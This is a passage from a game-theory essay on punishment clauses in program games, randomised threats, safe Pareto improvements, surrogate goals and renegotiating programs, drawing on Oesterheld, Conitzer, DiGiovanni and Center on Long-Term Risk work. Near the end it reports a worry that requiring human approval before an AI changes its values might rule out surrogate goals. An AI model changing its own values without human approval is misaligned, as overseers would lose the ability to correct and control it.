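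A program runs its punishment clause whenever the test fails, whether the punishment is Defect or Wreck, so a higher L doesn't by itself lower the chance of punishment. But an author who worries about false alarms will choose a test that requires stronger evidence for a severe punishment, and the reader will then miss more deviations, as in the table of cutoffs. Unlike a jury, the author can choose the penalty and the standard of proof together and check that the combination still deters. Andreoni's argument applies in full only where a person must approve the punishment.

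### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's random threats are useful when a punishment, such as Wreck, has only one level of severity. Schelling (1959) explains in *Randomization of threats and promises* that players in games of pure conflict randomise to stop their opponents from predicting them. A randomised threat has a different purpose and works only if the other side knows the odds.

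He also used chance to make threats credible. No government could convincingly promise to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation, but it could take a step that created some risk of a war neither side wanted. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. An August 2026 article in War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, recommends the idea for deterring China without setting off a catastrophic war. Programs don't need chance to be credible, but they can use it to control the size of a threat.

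Suppose a program always detects a defector, then plays Wreck with probability w and otherwise cooperates. As in Schelling's model, this deters defection if w is at least 1/(1 + L), which is about 9% when L is 10 and 0.1% when L is 1,000. At either minimum, a false alarm lowers each player's payoff by just under 1 on average. This average loss stays below 1 however bad Wreck is, because the minimum w falls as L rises.

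The worst outcome is still as bad as before. Over a million games with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the program would cause about 900 Wrecks at L = 10, or about ten at L = 1,000. The total losses are similar, but ten losses of 1,000 may be much harder to recover from than 900 losses of 10, and two players who meet only once can't average the loss over other games. The calculation also depends on knowing L. If the program's author thinks L is 100 and it is really 10,000, each player loses 99 on average per false alarm.

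Defecting a third of the time is still a better response to an ordinary defector than the random Wreck, because a false alarm then lowers the two players' combined payoff by about 0.67 instead of nearly 2.

Randomness is more useful for strengthening a mild response. A program that always defects against a defector can't deter a partner whose b is 4, because that partner gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the program instead plays Wreck with probability (b − 2)/(L − 2) and Defect otherwise, the partner no longer gains by defecting. For this partner, the probability is 25% when L = 10 and 0.2% when L = 1,000.

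### When a harsher clause pays for itself

A harsher clause benefits its author only when it deters partners that a milder one would not. Let s be the share of partners whose extra benefit b lies between 2 and L. They cooperate when threatened with Wreck but defect when threatened only with defection, so the harsher clause gets the author 3 instead of 1 with each of them. Let h be the share of partners that the program punishes whichever clause it has, because they always defect or use an incompatible cooperation scheme. With each of them, the author loses an extra L − 2 by playing Wreck instead of defecting.

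If one program reads the other and misses no deviations, Wreck is better for its author than defection when, approximately,

2s > ε(L + 1) + h(L − 2).

The first term on the right covers false alarms. It contains L + 1 because defecting by mistake would have earned the author 1 extra, while Wreck loses L. The table shows how large s must be.

| L | If ε and h are both 1% | If ε and h are both 0.1% |
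|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | Over 99% |

At L = 10, an author who reads 99% of partners correctly needs about one partner in ten to have a temptation that only Wreck can overcome. If all of these temptations are below 4, L = 4 deters the same partners, and the author needs only one such partner in 29. A larger L is worth choosing only if enough partners have temptations between the smaller L and the larger one.

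The formula counts only the author's payoff, so including losses to the partners and to bystanders would raise these thresholds. Less harmful remedies, such as a second simulation or shared random numbers, also leave fewer partners for the harsh clause to deter.

As s rises past its threshold, the author's best clause jumps straight from defection to Wreck. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, found similar jumps in a model of courts that sometimes convict innocent people, where a small increase in the harm from a crime can call for a much larger penalty. An author near the threshold who is wrong about a few partners in a hundred can therefore choose a clause that is far too harsh. The author loses little on average from this mistake at L = 4, but at L = 100 and a 1% error rate, an author who chooses Wreck when no partner needs it loses about 2 per game,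 the entire gain from cooperation.

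## Making an executed threat less destructive

Scaled responses make punishments smaller or rarer, so they can fail when the other player has more to gain than the author expected. Another remedy keeps the threat at full strength, but both sides agree in advance on something less destructive to do if the threat fails and would otherwise be carried out. Such an agreement is difficult to design because it must not give anyone less reason to comply.

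Researchers call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Bargainers often can't agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. For example, two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both refuse to toss a coin to decide who swerves. A safe Pareto improvement replaces every possible outcome with one that is at least as good for everyone, so the players can accept it without agreeing on what would otherwise happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes this as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before.

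### Sending leaders instead of armies

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a delegate, who can send an army or only the country's leader, and can demand the desert or give way. A country with an army beats one without, so both delegates send armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war.

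The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. They could encourage this by paying the delegates the same after a clash as they would after a war.

| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
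| Only country 1 demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country averages 0.75 with armies and 1 without. The countries don't need this estimate to see that the new instructions can't hurt them.

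The argument assumes that the delegates never choose a move that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption can fail if the names of the moves matter, as they do when people coordinate on whichever option stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as information outside the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply to games where context matters or requires translating the context along with the moves.

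Each country's instructions also have to depend on the other's, because a country that sends its army while the other leaves its own at home gets 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can enforce any safe improvement, provided the default gives each player at least their minimax payoff. In the desert example, each program plays the new game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise sends an army to demand the desert. This is another harsh punishment clause, because the armies set out even if the countries have only written incompatible versions of the same peace plan.

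### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal is something an agent starts to care about so that other agents will threaten it instead of what the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017.

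Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Bob can threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice changes her values so that she also strongly wants to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice gives in as often as she would have to a death threat, but if she refuses and Bob follows through, she is still alive.

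Bob needs a reason to threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill Alice. Suppose he would lose 10 units of utility by killing her and 9 by making the sphere, she would lose 100 if killed, and she gives in to either threat 80% of the time. Switching to the sphere lowers Bob's expected loss from following through from 2 to 1.8, and lowers Alice's, measured by her original values, from 20 to zero. Alice doesn't have to change her values in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that she only has to be as likely to concede to the substitute threat as to a real one that would be slightly worse for Bob to carry out.

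Alice's new goal is hard to design well. It shouldn't interfere with her everyday decisions, and Bob mustn't be able to threaten both it and her life at once. If the sphere is too cheap to make, she will attract more threats. If it is too expensive, Bob may target her life to punish her for adopting the goal. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side is likely to know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

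A surrogate goal also keeps a threat effective only if whoever decides whether to give in has that goal. An author choosing which program to submit loses points if the other program plays Wreck, but not if it creates a platinum sphere, so a clause threatening to create the sphere wouldn't deter the author from submitting a defector.

In simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the stronger would win 60% of the time, and each would lose 30 by fighting. A war would leave the stronger country with 30 on average and the weaker with 10, while a lottery with the same odds would leave them with 60 and 40. Facing a real war, the stronger country would have accepted any offer above 30, but with the lottery it has reason to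 hold out for 60. The countries therefore also have to commit to accepting the terms they would have accepted before.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé apply the idea to program games in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player starts with a default program, the one they would have submitted anyway, and wraps it in a renegotiation program that works as follows:

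1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against it.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It looks up which outcome each program proposes in place of that one. A proposal has to be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it makes its default move.

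In the Scheduling Game, the default programs are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", so the players would choose different slots and get 0. If both programs propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, the players meet there and get 1 each. Player 1 doesn't give up any bargaining power by doing this, because if player 2's default is the flexible program, the defaults agree on slot 1 and player 1 still gets 3.

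The same wrapper can reduce the losses from Wreck. Suppose again that 5% of partners use an incompatible cooperation scheme and L is 100, so a player's average payoff is −2. If every mismatched pair renegotiates from Wreck to mutual defection, the average rises to 2.9. If only half of them do so, it rises to 0.45.

Renegotiation can also limit the damage from a false alarm. Suppose player 1's program wrongly predicts that the defaults would lead to Wreck, while player 2's program correctly predicts that they would cooperate. Player 1's program switches to the agreed substitute and defects while player 2's program cooperates, so player 2 loses 3 instead of L. But if player 1's program fails to recognise player 2's as a renegotiation program, it runs its default and plays Wreck.

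DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that adding the wrapper can't hurt a player who is certain that nobody will punish them for it. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, the player gets the same as before, and if the proposals match, the player does at least as well.

### How far players will go

If two programs propose different outcomes, they fall back to their defaults. In an improved version, each program proposes a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs play an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for the other.

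The main theorem concerns each player's lowest payoff across the efficient outcomes of the whole game. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meeting at slot 1 or slot 2 and any lottery between them, so this lowest payoff is 1 for each player. The theorem states that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, a player can modify any program that might leave someone below this level so that it is willing to renegotiate up to that level, without expecting to do worse. If players choose the more accommodating program whenever they are indifferent, each is guaranteed at least their lowest efficient payoff.

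Players are willing to go this far because the offer gives the other side no more than complete surrender would. If player 1 accepts slot 3 as a fallback, player 2 gets 1, the same as for agreeing to slot 1. If player 1 instead offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each, a player 2 who would otherwise have agreed to slot 1 would have a reason to hold out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also prove that the guarantee can't be raised in general, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds, because each player may concede only a little per round if they expect the other to concede almost everything by the end.

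In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Wreck, the lowest efficient payoff is 0, which a player gets by cooperating while the other defects. The guarantee therefore limits each player's loss to 3 compared with mutual cooperation, whether L is 10 or 1,000. It doesn't restore cooperation, or even ensure the payoff of 1 that each would get from mutual defection.

The limit on what the other side receives also keeps the threat effective. Suppose player 2 is the earlier author with a bribe of 5, whom Wreck at L = 10 deters. If the programs replaced Wreck with mutual defection, player 2 would defect. They could instead agree that player 2's program cooperates while player 1's defects. Player 2 then gets 0, which is better than the −2 from Wreck plus the bribe but worse than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and player 1 gets 4 instead of −7. However, player 1 now gains from false alarms, so player 2 would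 want to be sure that player 1's program reads code accurately.

### Improvements that outsiders can check

A player who offers a fallback needs to know that the partner hasn't become more aggressive in response. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that each program can check exactly how the other would have responded to different programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement, since a partner might only have to verify that the agent's goals had changed.

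Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, and that could be enforced through courts or reputation. In one method, a token game, the players write meaningless moves on slips of paper, reveal them at the same time, and then take the actions they promised for that combination.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one example, the players face a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede outright. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, so player 2 would never do it by default.

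| Moves | Default payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5, which doesn't change how a player ranks any two gambles, so the players should write down the moves they would have made anyway. If both write "dare", they crash with probability only 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. For every other combination, player 2 concedes and player 1 gives back part of the resulting payoff of 8.

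An outside party can sometimes remove the destruction. In a version of Chicken without the concession, a crash still gives each player −9, and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The players agree never to crash. If both tokens are "dare", they swerve and pay an outsider the 24 points they saved by not crashing, so each still ends up at −9. Before playing, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 2/3, and selling it at that price raises each player's average from 2.67 to 3.

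In Becker's terms, the players have replaced a prison sentence with a fine. The scheme requires payoffs that players can transfer like money. The sale also must not affect how they play, so they might keep the price in escrow until they have played.

### When the offer invites a tougher partner

The payoff guarantee depends on each player being certain that the other's program won't treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that the other player would gain nothing from such treatment. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists reasons for doubt, including that a program might base its demands on a crude signal, such as whether the other program renegotiates at all, because responding to finer details could make it exploitable.

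The researcher Lukas Finnveden also found a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers its fallback even to a partner that has started to bargain harder. In the Scheduling Game, a player 2 who would have agreed to slot 1 loses nothing by holding out, since it gets 1 point either way, but player 1 drops from 3 points to 1. The offer gains player 1 one point for each clash it prevents and loses two for each new hold-out, so it helps player 1 only if it prevents more than twice as many clashes as it causes hold-outs. The Center expects that offering the fallback only to partners that don't bargain harder would fix this, but hasn't confirmed it.

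The theorem also assumes that players commit at the same time. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the Center still needs to check this.

### Disagreeing about which improvement to adopt

A game can have several safe improvements, and players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a second peace plan, under which one country gets the desert whenever the two leaders clash. They suggest that a player could accept whichever plan the other side demands, since both plans are better than war, though if both players did this they would need a rule for choosing.

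Overlapping sets of proposals solve part of this problem, but the programs still have to recognise each other. If two authors write renegotiation programs to different templates, each program classifies the other as one that doesn't renegotiate, and both run their defaults. Neither author has a reason to prefer one template over another, so agreeing on a template is easier than settling a dispute over fairness. Authors who never communicate could still choose different ones.

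More powerful methods of finding safe improvements can make it harder for the players to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments offered safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to increase the conflict over which improvement to adopt, because a payment can shift gains from one player to the other. Changing the delegates' goals, as in the desert example, tended to leave less to bargain over.

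### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

Even if a safe improvement doesn't change the original programs' demands, players may choose more demanding programs because they expect conflict to do less harm. Consider the two agents who divide 100 by demanding 60 or 40 and lose K each if both demand 60. Suppose one is 80% sure the other will demand 40. With K = 1,000, demanding 60 would average −152, so the agent demands 40. If it expects a fallback to reduce K to zero, demanding 60 averages 48, so it demands 60. If the other agent also demands 60 and doesn't use the fallback, both lose 1,000.

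A partner who foresees this might refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that could reassure them:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if its partner hadn't taken part in the improvement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that its partner wouldn't take part.

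The agent in the example can satisfy participation independence by demanding 60 from everyone. Its partner then does no worse by taking part than by refusing. But the agent violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded 40 if it had known the partner wouldn't take part.

Renegotiation programs submitted at the same time automatically satisfy participation independence, because each contains a fixed default program. In the setting that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study, this and the assumption about punishment are enough for players to want the improvement. The Center says the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear. One point in favour of the requirement is that, when it is met, adopting the improvement can't make conflict with non-participants more likely.

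Whether an agent meets the stronger condition may depend on the order in which it makes its commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal is worse off, by its own values, when someone carries out a threat against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands modest. An agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal lacks this reason, because it knows that threats will harm only a goal it does not yet hold. The Center worries that AI developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI from changing its values without human approval, even when nobody is left to ask.

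### Combining the two remedies

Scaled responses and safe improvements cover different failures.

| Failure | Scaled response | Safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A program misreads a cooperative partner | Shrinks the punishment whatever program the partner uses | Softens the punishment if both programs renegotiate |
| Two cooperation schemes don't match | Helps if the programs disagree by degrees, but not if each classifies the other as a full defector | Helps if the programs share a template and a proposal |
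| The partner's temptation is larger than expected | May fail to deter | Keeps the full threat against anyone who doesn't take part |
| The partner hasn't adopted the same remedy | Still works | Does nothing |

Combining a small chance of executing a threat with a less destructive outcome requires some care, because a small chance of a mild outcome may not deter. Take the earlier dispute over $100, where player 1 demands about $67 and player 2 thinks $50 is fair, and suppose that a refusal starts a conflict that leaves each at −1,000. Player 2's program can make the demand unprofitable by refusing it 1.6% of the time. If the programs then agree to replace the conflict with a failure to reach a deal, worth 0 to each, the same refusal rate leaves player 1 with about $66 on average, which is more than the $50 from a fair demand.

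To deter the demand again, player 2's program has to refuse about 25% of the time, as in the original dispute. The players then lose a combined average of about $25 to refusals, down from about $33, and neither risks −1,000. But player 2's program is now tougher on partners who renegotiate. This seems to violate participation independence, although player 1 averages $50 either way.

A surrogate goal avoids this adjustment if a delegate with that goal makes player 1's demands. The delegate dislikes the harmless substitute as much as the conflict it replaces, so a refusal rate of 1.6% still deters it. If the delegate makes the demand anyway, the players lose only about $1.60 on average. Baumann notes that surrogate goals can be combined with any other defence against extortion. He suggests adopting them before making commitments that threateners would resent, such as a policy of refusing to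 give in, so that retaliation targets the surrogate.
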